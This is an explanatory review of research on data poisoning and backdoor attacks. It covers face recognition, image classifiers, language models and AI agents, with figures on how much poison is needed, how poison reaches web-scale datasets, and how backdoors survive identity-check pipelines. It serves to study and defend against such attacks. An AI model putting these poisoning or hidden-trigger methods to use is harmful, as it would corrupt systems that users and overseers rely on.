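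In the more general glasses attack, Chen and colleagues digitally added the same pair of sunglasses to pictures of various people and labelled every picture as the target person. After training on 57 such pictures, the model identified about 90 percent of faces wearing the sunglasses as the target. Its accuracy on normal pictures stayed between 97.5 and 98 percent, compared with 97.83 percent for a clean model. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor.

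The trigger can also be fainter in the training pictures than in the attack. The researchers blended glasses into the training pictures at 20 percent opacity, which is hard to see, then used them at full strength against the trained model. Fifty-seven poisoned pictures were still enough for purple sunglasses, but with a large pair of black-framed reading glasses the attack worked only 7 percent of the time. It took 577 pictures to raise the success rate above 90 percent for every pattern they tried.

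The 57 poisoned pictures were only about 0.01 percent of the 600,000 total, but they would make up about a tenth of the pictures under a typical target's name, because the dataset had roughly 470 pictures per person. Someone who looked through that person's pictures would have a fair chance of noticing the sunglasses.

Five friends of the researchers then wore real glasses in front of a camera. In each test, the poison included edited pictures and photos of the other four in the same glasses, so the training data contained no photos of the wearer. With sunglasses, the model identified two of the five as the target in every photo after 40 poisoned pictures. The other three didn't reach 100 percent even with 200. An attacker must design the printed frames of Sharif and colleagues for a particular wearer, but anyone can wear ordinary glasses that serve as a trigger.

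*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses backdoor. Its model was 97.8 percent accurate on clean pictures, and the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time. Both papers attacked a model that picks from a fixed list of names. In a photo service or a door lock, a backdoor would also have to survive face detection and embedding comparison.

### Poison with correct labels

Changed labels can expose an attack, because a person who checks the data can see that a picture of one man has another man's name on it. A clean-label attack avoids this because every poisoned picture appears to match its label.

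Shafahi and colleagues start with a target t, the input they want the model to get wrong, and a base picture b from the class they want it mistaken for. Suppose t is a particular photo of a fish and b is a photo of a dog. They then compute a poison picture p:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the model's internal representation of x, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in that representation, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog, and β sets the balance between them. The result looks like the original dog photo, so a person labels it "dog", but its internal representation is very close to that of the fish.

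Many developers take an existing network and retrain only its last layer, which draws a boundary between the classes. An attacker who wants a particular fish photo classified as a dog can add a poison image that is labeled "dog" but that the network places among the fish, very close to the target photo. To classify the poison image correctly, the new boundary has to put that spot on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too. Nobody has altered or mislabeled the target photo, and it doesn't have to be in the training data.

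Shafahi and colleagues tried this with 1,099 different targets, using one poison picture each time in a training set of 1,801. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. They say that 100% success isn't generally possible. In their test, the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poison.

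If the victim retrains the whole network, a single poison picture fails. The earlier layers change so that the network again represents the poison like the pictures it resembles, while its representation of the target stays the same. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poison pictures made from different bases, each with a faint image of the target laid over it at 30 percent opacity. The model then classified a bird as a dog about 60 percent of the time. In another test, attacks on aeroplane pictures succeeded 53 percent of the time for randomly chosen targets and 70 percent for unusual ones that the model was already unsure about.

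The pictures in these tests were tiny, and such an overlay is often hard to recognise at that size. It might be more obvious in a full-size photo.

The attack also assumes that the attacker has the network the victim will start from, which is realistic when the victim uses a popular public model. Later work relaxed this assumption. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, built clean-label poison for models the attacker hadn't seen. *MetaPoison* presented the first clean-label attack that worked on networks trained from scratch, whereas the whole-network tests by Shafahi and colleagues began with an already trained network.

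### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training. Those examples don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the tests don't reveal the backdoor. Developers could find it by testing with the trigger, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

A targeted error is even harder to find. Testing can't reveal it unless the target is in the test set, and even then, one misclassified picture would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in the dog and fish test. Accuracy in those experiments fell from 99.5 percent by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4. Training the same model twice could easily produce a difference that small.

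Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, use a very simple model with two classes to show mathematically why a backdoor reduces accuracy so little. The poison makes the model slightly worse at one class and slightly better at the other, and these effects nearly cancel out. The net loss in accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth as much poison reduces accuracy by about a hundredth as much.

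Breaking accuracy down by class can sometimes hint at poisoning. In the traffic sign table, the model with the bomb trigger lost only 3 points of accuracy on average but 12 points on speed limit signs, the class its poisoned examples were labeled as. A developer might investigate that drop, but couldn't tell from it alone whether the cause was an attack or ordinary bad luck in training.

### How poison gets into the training data

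Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can add data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could do so. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the websites have since closed, so anyone can buy their domain names and serve different pictures at the old addresses, which the dataset still pairs with the original captions.

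At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, for no more than $60 a year. Face datasets were more exposed because they were older. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.17 percent of VGG Face, 0.32 percent of PubFig and 0.61 percent of FaceScrub. PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader check that a picture hasn't changed, but almost none of the download tools used them.

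The researchers bought several domains for each dataset and counted visitors, without serving any poison. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the attack, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. CLIP trains an image model and a text model together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings, which also makes free-text photo search possible. The poison made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90 percent of the time.

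Researchers have also described an attack on Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots taken twice a month, and the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order. If someone edits a page just before it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot even after editors undo it on the live site.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack, and six of the ten datasets they first studied adopted their advice on integrity checks. The prices and specific gaps they reported are therefore out of date. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

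People can also add training data by using a product. The retailer in the spam example could do this by emailing employees of the target organisation. If a photo service learned from its users' libraries, every upload could become training data, including pictures that some people alter to protect themselves from face recognition.

The people who label training data can also poison it, though they are a smaller group. Companies often have an in-house team or outside contractors label their data, and Chen and colleagues point out that one dishonest member of such a team could add the five to fifty pictures their attacks need. Language model developers also buy examples from contractors for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) name these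 contractors as a possible route for poisoning but say that its feasibility is less well studied than that of poisoning the web.

A backdoor can also arrive inside a pretrained model. Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a backdoored US traffic sign model on clean Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9 percent of clean signs but only 61.6 percent of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 percent for a model built from one without a backdoor. The backdoor survived in a weaker form that caused errors but not one particular answer. Attackers could lower accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1 percent by amplifying the neurons that responded to it before releasing the original model, although accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 percent.

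Attackers have repeated chances to poison a model that keeps learning while in use. An early example was Autograph, a program that wrote signatures for malicious network traffic and updated itself from the traffic it monitored. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that made it learn signatures matching harmless traffic. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor in a language model.

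### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers have usually stated poisoned data as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models should be safer, because 0.1 percent of a huge dataset is more than most attackers could produce.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a few hundred random words or word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it sees the trigger.

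Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model. The backdoor took hold at a similar stage of training in all the models. The researchers suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the extra clean data in their training.

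Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed barely changed when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is strong evidence for the simple backdoors the researchers tested, but writing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model. They also didn't check whether the backdoors planted in early training would survive the fine-tuning that commercial models go through.

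*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated backdoor, in which a trigger makes an AI agent secretly use a software tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but this backdoor needed more of them. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. So 250 examples isn't a general threshold. The clean data kept the agent from misbehaving without the trigger, so an attacker who added more poison than there was clean data risked giving the backdoor away.

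Theory gives only a partial explanation. Seddik and Seddik calculated how strong a trigger must be for a given share of poison. In a linear model, poisoning shifts the weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the poisoned share of the training data and α is the trigger's strength. Adding the trigger to an input moves the input a distance α in the same direction, so the total effect depends on πα². If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger to have the same effect. A model that learns its own features, as deep networks do, can develop a detector for the trigger. The effect then depends on πα⁴, and the trigger must be only about 3.2 times stronger.

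They present this as consistent with what Souly and colleagues found, and it does show why deep networks need less poison than older theory predicted. But it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant as clean data grows. In the formula, adding clean data makes the attack harder unless the trigger gets stronger, and Souly and colleagues never had to strengthen their trigger.

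*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker needs to know only rough limits on the range of the data and something about the training settings. The proof covers linear models and a basic type of neural network under specific conditions, so it doesn't show what a typical attack would need.

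### Do vision models follow the same pattern?

There doesn't seem to be a study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the experiment for vision models, with a fixed number of poisoned pictures and a growing dataset. Recent papers mostly report percentages. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses models with 1, 5 and 10 percent poison, because attacks with less generally fail, and some of the models at 1 percent are vulnerable only 40 to 70 percent of the time. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did badly at 1 percent in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, worked consistently at about 5 percent. When the size of the dataset stays the same, a higher share also means more poisoned pictures, so these results can't show whether the share or the number matters. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which poisons CLIP through its captions, varies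 the amount of data but keeps the share of poison fixed, so it can't settle the question either.

Percentages can also exaggerate differences between models. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that poisoning 0.01 percent of the training data is enough for CLIP, while ordinary image classifiers generally need 1 to 10 percent. But 0.01 percent of a 3-million-picture CLIP dataset is 300 pictures, and 1 percent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, is 500. The hundredfold difference in percentage is less than a twofold difference in the number of pictures.

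The best evidence on vision comes from an earlier paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, in which Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a fixed number of poisoned pictures into CLIP datasets of different sizes. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, it was just as strong up to a million pictures but weaker at 2 and 3 million. They also found that larger models were easier to backdoor. The results look much like the later result for language models, except that the number of poisoned pictures needed seems to rise slowly as the dataset grows.

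The attacks on a single chosen picture fit less well with the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters. Three poisoned examples in a dataset of 3 million succeeded 40 percent of the time, but 15 in a different dataset of 15 million succeeded only 20 percent of the time. The backdoor tests also stopped at 3 million pictures because larger tests would have cost too much, and LAION-400M is more than a hundred times that size.

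## Can altered photos mislead face recognition in photo services?

In published tests, most of them from 2018 to 2022, altered photos have misled commercial face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, a large Chinese provider. Newer work suggests that many such alterations protect people from recognition much less than those tests implied.

The attacker in this research is often someone who doesn't want strangers to identify them. Companies such as Clearview AI have copied billions of photos from the web to build face search engines, and researchers responded with tools that alter a photo before its owner posts it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, therefore call the user the "attacker" and the company the "defender", even though the company invades the user's privacy. The same alterations could also sabotage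 a service people want to use, for example by mixing up the face groups in a shared photo library.

### Fawkes: teaching a model a false likeness

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that adds a faint perturbation, called a cloak, to each of a user's photos. To cloak photos of a user named Alice, the program searches a public dataset for another person whose embeddings are very unlike hers. It pairs each photo of Alice with a photo of that person. Then, as in an impersonation attack, it searches for a barely visible change that moves the embedding of Alice's photo towards the other person's.

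If a company trains a model on these photos, the model associates Alice's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When a street camera later photographs her, her real embedding falls elsewhere, and the model identifies her as the person whose embedding is nearest. This works only if someone else's embedding is close to hers. In one test, the model failed to recognise the user 68 percent of the time when it was trained to recognise only two people, and more than 99 percent of the time when it was trained to recognise more than six.

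For the commercial tests, the researchers used 82 photos of one co-author. They gave each service 50 as reference photos, then asked it to identify the co-author in the other 32, which they left unaltered. The table shows the percentage of those 32 photos in which each service failed to do so.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak built on a resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0 | 100 | 100 |
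| Amazon Rekognition | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Face++ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The cloaks in the last column came from a substitute model that the researchers had trained to resist adversarial inputs. This training makes attacks built on the model transfer better to other models. The scores are perfect, but they come from a single face.

In a laboratory test, the protection from cloaking fell below 39 percent once more than 15 percent of the user's photos in the training data were unaltered. Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account under another name and filling it with photos of someone else, altered so that their embeddings match the user's real face. The model then learns to associate that face with the second name as well. This kept protection above 87 percent as long as fewer than 31 percent of the user's own photos were unaltered, but the user had to know which embedding model the company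 used.

### Face-Off and LowKey: breaking the match

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a program aimed at social networks that tag faces when someone uploads a picture. The program finds the face and computes a perturbation that moves the face's embedding away from the person's other photos or towards somebody else's. It multiplies the perturbation by an amplification factor and adds the result to the photo. A larger factor makes the change more visible but more likely to fool a model the program had no access to.

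In August 2018, the researchers altered pictures of the actor Matt Damon to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio in the embedding space. When the changes were amplified enough, Azure, Rekognition and Face++ all stopped matching the pictures to Damon. The same files still worked on all three services in August 2020, despite two years of updates.

A broader test covered 30 pairings of six celebrities and measured how often the right name was among a service's top three guesses. With one of the attack methods, the rate was 78 to 96 percent at an amplification of 1.8, depending on the service, and 6 to 35 percent at 8.2.

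People may not want to post the more strongly altered versions. In a user study with amplifications from 1.4 to 2.4, only 40 percent of participants were willing to upload at least one of the altered portraits they saw, though they minded less when the face was a small part of the picture. These portraits and the pictures used to test face recognition were made with different substitute models, so the amplification factors aren't exactly comparable. Still, many people rejected changes much milder than the ones that worked reliably.

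Cherepanova and colleagues released LowKey, a similar tool with a web page for processing photos, in January 2021. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, point out two sensible choices in its design. When LowKey searches for a perturbation, it accounts for how a recognition system finds and straightens a face. Its developers also tested whether a search would return other photos of the same person, which is closer to what a face search engine does than comparing two versions of one picture.

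The difference between misleading a model's training and breaking a match is often small in practice. Amazon Rekognition, for example, compares each new face with stored ones instead of training a new network on a customer's photos. A Fawkes cloak then puts Alice's stored embeddings in the wrong place but leaves the model unchanged. Papers on these tools call this data poisoning, though the user has corrupted the reference data rather than the training data.

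### FoggySight: crowding a search with decoys

Altering new photos does little for someone whose old ones are already in a company's database. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2021) propose that volunteers, called protectors, alter their own photos so that their embeddings are close to the average embedding of the protected person's stored photos. A search for that person should then return photos of many protectors.

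The researchers tested this on 19 people with 50 photos each. When the protectors had the search engine's model, they needed two to four decoys for every unaltered photo of the protected person. Azure Face, whose model they didn't have, was much harder to fool. To get its identification rate below 10 percent, they needed a perturbation limit about 12 times as large and 36 decoys for each unaltered photo, or 1,800 decoys for someone with 50 photos online.

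Evtimov and colleagues present the scheme as a way to create plausible deniability and warn that it is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who need to avoid discovery.

If one protector supplies too many of the decoys for a particular person, the search may identify that protector as the person in the photo, so the researchers recommend spreading the work among many people. A saboteur could instead flood a search engine with decoys so that a search for one person returns a particular innocent person. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge that the protected person doesn't have to agree, because protectors can build decoys from photos that are already public.

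### An attack on face grouping

Photo apps mostly sort faces into groups. The closest published test of that task is an attack on Face++'s album clustering service, which Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra presented in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (NeurIPS 2022). They altered all 280 photos they used, ten each of 28 people.

The service returned only a group number for each photo, with no scores to guide an attack, so the researchers trained their own clustering model as a substitute, using the full dataset from which the 280 photos came. They then trained a second network to perturb any photo so that the substitute would put it in the wrong group, and uploaded the altered photos to Face++.

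They measured the result with normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the real people exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. The average over ten random selections of photos fell from about 0.97 to 0.62. In the examples they show, most of the altered faces ended up in the same two groups.

This is a substantial drop, but the conditions favoured the attackers. Their substitute model was trained on the same 28 people, and the album contained no unaltered photos. The experiment didn't test a more likely attack, in which a saboteur adds a few altered photos to a library of normal ones in the hope of merging two people's groups or splitting one person's.

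### Why the company has the advantage

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that altering photos can't protect people in the long run because users have to act first. A user must choose an alteration before posting a photo and can't change it once a company has copied the file, but the company can switch to a better model whenever one appears. Faces change slowly enough that a photo from ten years ago is still useful, so the alteration has to fool every model the company might adopt during that time.

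The experiments used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, the researchers altered all the photos that a company would find online, then tested whether the system could identify that person in unaltered ones. Against an ordinary model called WebFace, LowKey and two versions of Fawkes raised the error rate from 8 percent to between 55 and 77 percent.

The researchers then simulated a company that knows about the tools. They ran Fawkes and LowKey on the photos of half the celebrities and retrained the model to give altered and unaltered pictures of the same person similar embeddings. The retrained model made no more errors on people who had altered their photos than on anyone else. The researchers needed only public access to the tools, not their source code. They also trained a detector that recognised altered photos with 99.8 percent precision and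 recall. A company could use such a detector to discard altered photos and keep any unaltered ones.

A company that knows nothing about the tools can still defeat them by waiting for newer face recognition models. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, had a substantial effect only on WebFace, the model its developers had designed it against. An updated version from April 2021 worked against several established models but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace too, but failed against a version of the image and text model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

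These results are hard to reconcile with Fawkes's perfect scores on commercial services. But the two tests aren't directly comparable, because Shan and colleagues tested one person on services whose models they couldn't inspect.

Switching to a better tool didn't protect people who had already used a worse one. When half of a user's photos had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the face recognition error rate was only 6 percent, even on the model the new cloak was designed to fool. A single unaltered photo also greatly reduced the protection. Most people already have unaltered photos online, and a company could choose to use only photos posted before these tools existed.

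Companies may not want resistant models because they are less accurate on normal photos. In one test by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, training a model to resist attacks lowered its accuracy on unaltered faces from 60.1 to 48.2 percent. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoid most of this loss by running an accurate model first and the resistant one only when the first finds no confident match. Fewer than 2 percent of unaltered photos went through both models, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's alone.

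Shan and colleagues had conceded part of this in their original paper, writing that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof. When they tested it against a company with an unusually resistant model, protection fell to 64 percent. A more visible cloak restored it to 100 percent, but a user would have to know to apply the stronger cloak before posting. *Oriole* (2021) also presents an attack on Fawkes and warns that Fawkes may be vulnerable to an opponent with white-box access.

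Shan and colleagues expected cloaks to evolve along with recognition systems. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that users cannot win such an arms race, because a better cloak protects only the photos people post after it becomes available. They call for legislation instead. They also worry that the tools could reduce people's privacy by persuading them to post photos they would otherwise have kept offline.

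The argument is strong when a company keeps its photos and is willing to process them again. It is less helpful for predicting how soon a company will do so, and the Face-Off pictures kept working for two years. It also doesn't apply to someone who changes their appearance in front of the camera, for example with patterned glasses, because that person acts after the company has chosen its model and can try something else next time.

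### Tests against current models

Parlayıcı and colleagues found a more basic problem with the success rates in this field. Real systems align and crop each face before computing its embedding, but of the 13 protection methods the researchers examined, published between 2021 and 2026, only the earliest, TIP-IM, was tested with face detection and alignment. Tests of the others mostly shrank the whole photo to the model's input size or cropped a box around the face.

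Face alignment samples the picture at different points, so a perturbation made of fine detail may work only when the software reads the exact pixels the perturbation was designed for. In one test, moving the sampling points by half an output pixel cut the success rate of a standard gradient attack by as much as 55.5 percentage points.

The researchers ran the same altered files through both kinds of preprocessing and gave them to three newer face models that the attacks hadn't used as substitutes. They counted an alteration as successful if the model no longer matched the photo to its unaltered version. The table gives average success rates in percent. MI-FGSM is a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method. The "allocating" attack, which the same researchers developed earlier, concentrates its changes on the face.

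| Attack | Whole photo shrunk | Face aligned and cropped |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| MI-FGSM, designed for alignment | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Allocating | 75.5 | 35.1 |
| Allocating, designed for alignment | 93.0 | 83.9 |

Face alignment made the standard attack almost useless. Including the alignment step in the search for the perturbation restored most of the attack's lost effectiveness, so the newer models are still vulnerable to an attacker who accounts for alignment. LowKey included this step in 2021, but most later methods left it out.

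The same gap appeared in commercial services. MI-FGSM protected 72 percent of photos in the usual laboratory test, but only 13.1 percent on Face++ and 8 percent on Amazon Rekognition. Designing the attacks for alignment raised their success on Face++ by 27 and 43 percentage points.

The main experiments didn't include Fawkes or LowKey, so they don't show how well those two tools work today. There is little other recent evidence on them. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) generated faces from the embeddings of photos altered with Fawkes. MobileFace, a small recognition model, still often matched the generated faces to the original person, which suggests that the embeddings kept much of the real identity. *AuraMask* (2026) offers protective filters that look like ordinary photo effects and take one to three seconds to apply, while older tools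 can take minutes. It compares these filters with Fawkes and LowKey on ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet, all from 2018 or earlier.

### What this means for Google Photos, Apple Photos and Ente

None of these studies tested Google Photos or Apple Photos. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show an altered picture of Matt Damon that Google's image search, a separate product, identified as Leonardo DiCaprio.

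Altered photos may be less effective in a personal library than in the tests. The owner usually has many unaltered pictures of the same people, and both companies' apps can also use clothing to recognize them. A person who wants to stay out of a friend's face groups normally can't alter the pictures on the friend's phone. The companies can also process a library again with a newer model, an advantage they share with face search engines.

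Ente's design is easier to reason about because it is published. One of the three newer models in the alignment test has the same architecture as Ente's MobileFaceNet, though not necessarily the same parameters. The standard attack lost at least 90 percent of its protection on all three models. An attacker who used Ente's own alignment code and model to search for a perturbation would probably do much better, but nobody in these studies tried this.

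## Can one compromised model defeat a whole face identity check?

In laboratory tests, a backdoor in a single model often made a face identity check accept the wrong person. But the main attacks also needed an insider's help, and one of the strongest almost never worked with a different liveness check.

### How a face identity check works

A face check in a banking app or at an office door often uses one-to-one verification, in which the user claims an identity and the program compares their face with the reference it stored for that person at enrolment. This is a narrower task than sorting many faces into groups, as a photo service does.

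The pipeline is like a photo service's, with one extra model, a liveness check. The detector also marks facial landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, which the alignment code uses. Before the aligned face reaches the embedding model, the liveness check classifies it as a live person or a spoof, such as a printed photo or a video on a screen.

An attacker therefore has to get past three models in a row, and a trigger that works on one may fail on the next.

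### One backdoor, 20 pipelines

In *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026) measured how often triggers get through the whole pipeline. They built 20 pipelines from two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding models, and tried 15 attack scenarios with at most one backdoored model at a time.

In this attack, an insider who is allowed to enrol does so while wearing the trigger. Someone else later wears the same trigger and tries to pass as the insider. If this works, that person gets the insider's access rights. The insider can give or sell the trigger to any number of people.

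The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor in the detectors. One makes the detector report a face wherever the trigger appears, even if there is only a printed pattern. The pattern is the same every time, so its embeddings match each other. The other makes the detector report rotated facial landmarks when the trigger appears. To create it, the researchers put the trigger on real faces in the poisoned training photos and rotated the landmark labels by 30 degrees. The alignment code, working as written, then tilts the face to fit the rotated landmarks. The later models were not trained on faces aligned this way, and embedding models often produced similar embeddings for different people.

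The researchers attacked the liveness check by adding a trigger to spoofs and relabelling them "live". They attacked the embedding model by adding a trigger to photos of many people and labelling all the photos as one person, so the model learned to place anyone wearing the trigger in the same region of the embedding space. Earlier work on this kind of model had also required control over the training procedure, but this attack needed only poisoned data.

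Tested alone, the best detector backdoors succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, the liveness backdoors 99.9 to 100 percent, and the embedding backdoors with changed labels about 100 percent. Accuracy on normal faces barely changed in most cases.

For whole pipelines, the researchers calculated a survival rate:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share of those that pass the liveness check × share of pairs of different people that match

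For example, a small patch used with a backdoored embedding model gave a success rate of 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 19.8 percent. The formula counts detection and liveness only once, although the insider's face also has to pass both, so the result is best read as the attacker's chance of success after the insider has enrolled.

The table gives percentages for one pipeline, with a MobileNetV1 detector, the AENet liveness check and the MobileFaceNet embedding model. The last column shows the lowest and highest survival rates across all 20 pipelines. "Stripes" refers to the stronger tested version of a wave pattern blended into the picture.

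| Backdoored model and trigger | Detected | Passed liveness check | Matched | Survival rate | All 20 pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: shifted landmarks, stripes | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 | 0.7–93.9 |
| Detector: shifted landmarks, solid patch | 99.5 | 35.5 | 83.3 | 29.4 | 0.2–32.2 |
| Detector: false face, stripes | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 | 68.3–84.1 |
| Liveness check: stripes | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 | 18.5–91.5 |
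| Liveness check: glasses | 97.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 15.0–68.0 |
| Liveness check: small patch | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.2–8.8 |
| Liveness check: optimised patch | 99.1 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.0–3.1 |
| Embedding model: stripes | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 | 34.8–78.3 |
| Embedding model: small patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 17.7–20.8 |

### Why some combinations failed

The landmark attack with stripes had the highest survival rate of all, but only with one liveness check. It survived 82 to 94 percent of the time with AENet, but less than 2 percent with the other liveness check, MobileNetV2, because that model rejected nearly all the tilted faces, even though nobody had trained it to recognise this attack. The false-face attack with stripes was more dependable, surviving at least 68 percent of the time in every pipeline.

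Testing a single model can give misleading results. The optimised patch fooled both liveness checks 100 percent of the time when the researchers tested them alone, but it almost never worked against a full pipeline. The researchers suspect that alignment damages the patch's fine pattern, much as it weakened the altered photos tested by Parlayıcı and colleagues.

The small patch used with the backdoored embedding model failed for a different reason. The model matched nearly every pair of people wearing the patch, but the clean liveness check had already rejected four out of five of their faces, even though they were live.

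Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoor is enough to hijack the system. This is true of many of the pipelines they tested, but the stripes themselves caused many of the false matches. When only the liveness check had a backdoor, the clean MobileFaceNet matched 89.6 percent of pairs of different people with stripes on their faces. With a backdoor in MobileFaceNet itself, the rate was 95.3 percent. The backdoor mattered more for other embedding models, where the match rate rose from about 65 to 96 percent for ResNet50 and from 21 to 48 percent for IRSE50. These comparisons are rough because the first figure in each comes from spoofs and the second from live faces.

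The survival rate also omits a simpler attack on a backdoored liveness model, in which the attacker holds up a printed photo of the real account holder with the small patch on it. The photo would probably match the account without an insider or an error in the embedding model. In the full pipelines, the backdoored AENet accepted 41 to 43 percent of spoofs with this patch, and the backdoored MobileNetV2 accepted 71 to 74 percent.

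### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be able to corrupt a model's training data, for example by supplying the data or tampering with a supplier's files. In the main tests, the poisoned share was 5 or 10 percent for detectors, 10 percent for liveness checks, and 5 percent for embedding models when the labels were changed. When Le Roux and colleagues lowered the share for one embedding model, the attack still worked almost perfectly at 0.05 percent but failed at 0.01 percent. They think poisoned photos appeared too rarely at the lower rate, so the model forgot the trigger in between.

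Hiding the poison can make the attacker's job much harder. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) embedded the features of one particular spoof in photos of live people, with hardly any visible change, and left the labels as they were. The trained liveness check then accepted that spoof as live. The attack succeeded every time in two test set-ups, but only after the researchers had replaced 50 or 60 percent of the live training photos, and it did much worse in other set-ups. An attacker who can replace half of the live photos has nearly as much control as the supplier of the whole dataset.

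The insider must also be able to enrol while wearing the trigger. Someone supervising enrolment would notice a person holding up a printed pattern, and would probably notice a patch on the face. The liveness checks in the study were fairly simple, and Le Roux and colleagues say they didn't have access to the private datasets and expert methods that companies use.

Most of the tests used digitally altered photos. When the researchers printed the false-face trigger on paper and showed it to a camera, it still worked more than 95 percent of the time. The landmark trigger made the detector flicker between right and wrong positions, so they didn't calculate a rate. They also built a backdoor that responds to an ordinary beige sticky note and tested it on ten people over two days. About 70 percent of picture pairs matched when taken on the same day, but only about 20 percent when taken on different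 days. The lower figure is more relevant to a door or an app, where people normally enrol once and return later. Drawing on the note or covering two of its edges stopped it from working.

### Why master faces mostly failed

A "master face" would remove the need for an insider, because it would match many people who had enrolled normally. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) built a backdoor of this kind into a Siamese network, which takes two photos and outputs the probability that they show the same person. The attackers controlled the training, put their own face into some of the training pairs, and labelled those pairs "same person". *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* reports a high success rate with only 1 percent of the pairs poisoned.

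Le Roux and colleagues tried to build master faces for modern embedding models, but their success rate never exceeded 15.2 percent, and the highest rates came from poorly trained models. In a Siamese network, the layers that compare the two photos are trained, so they can learn an exception for one face. The newer systems compare embeddings with a fixed rule, so a master face's embedding would have to be close to everyone's at once.

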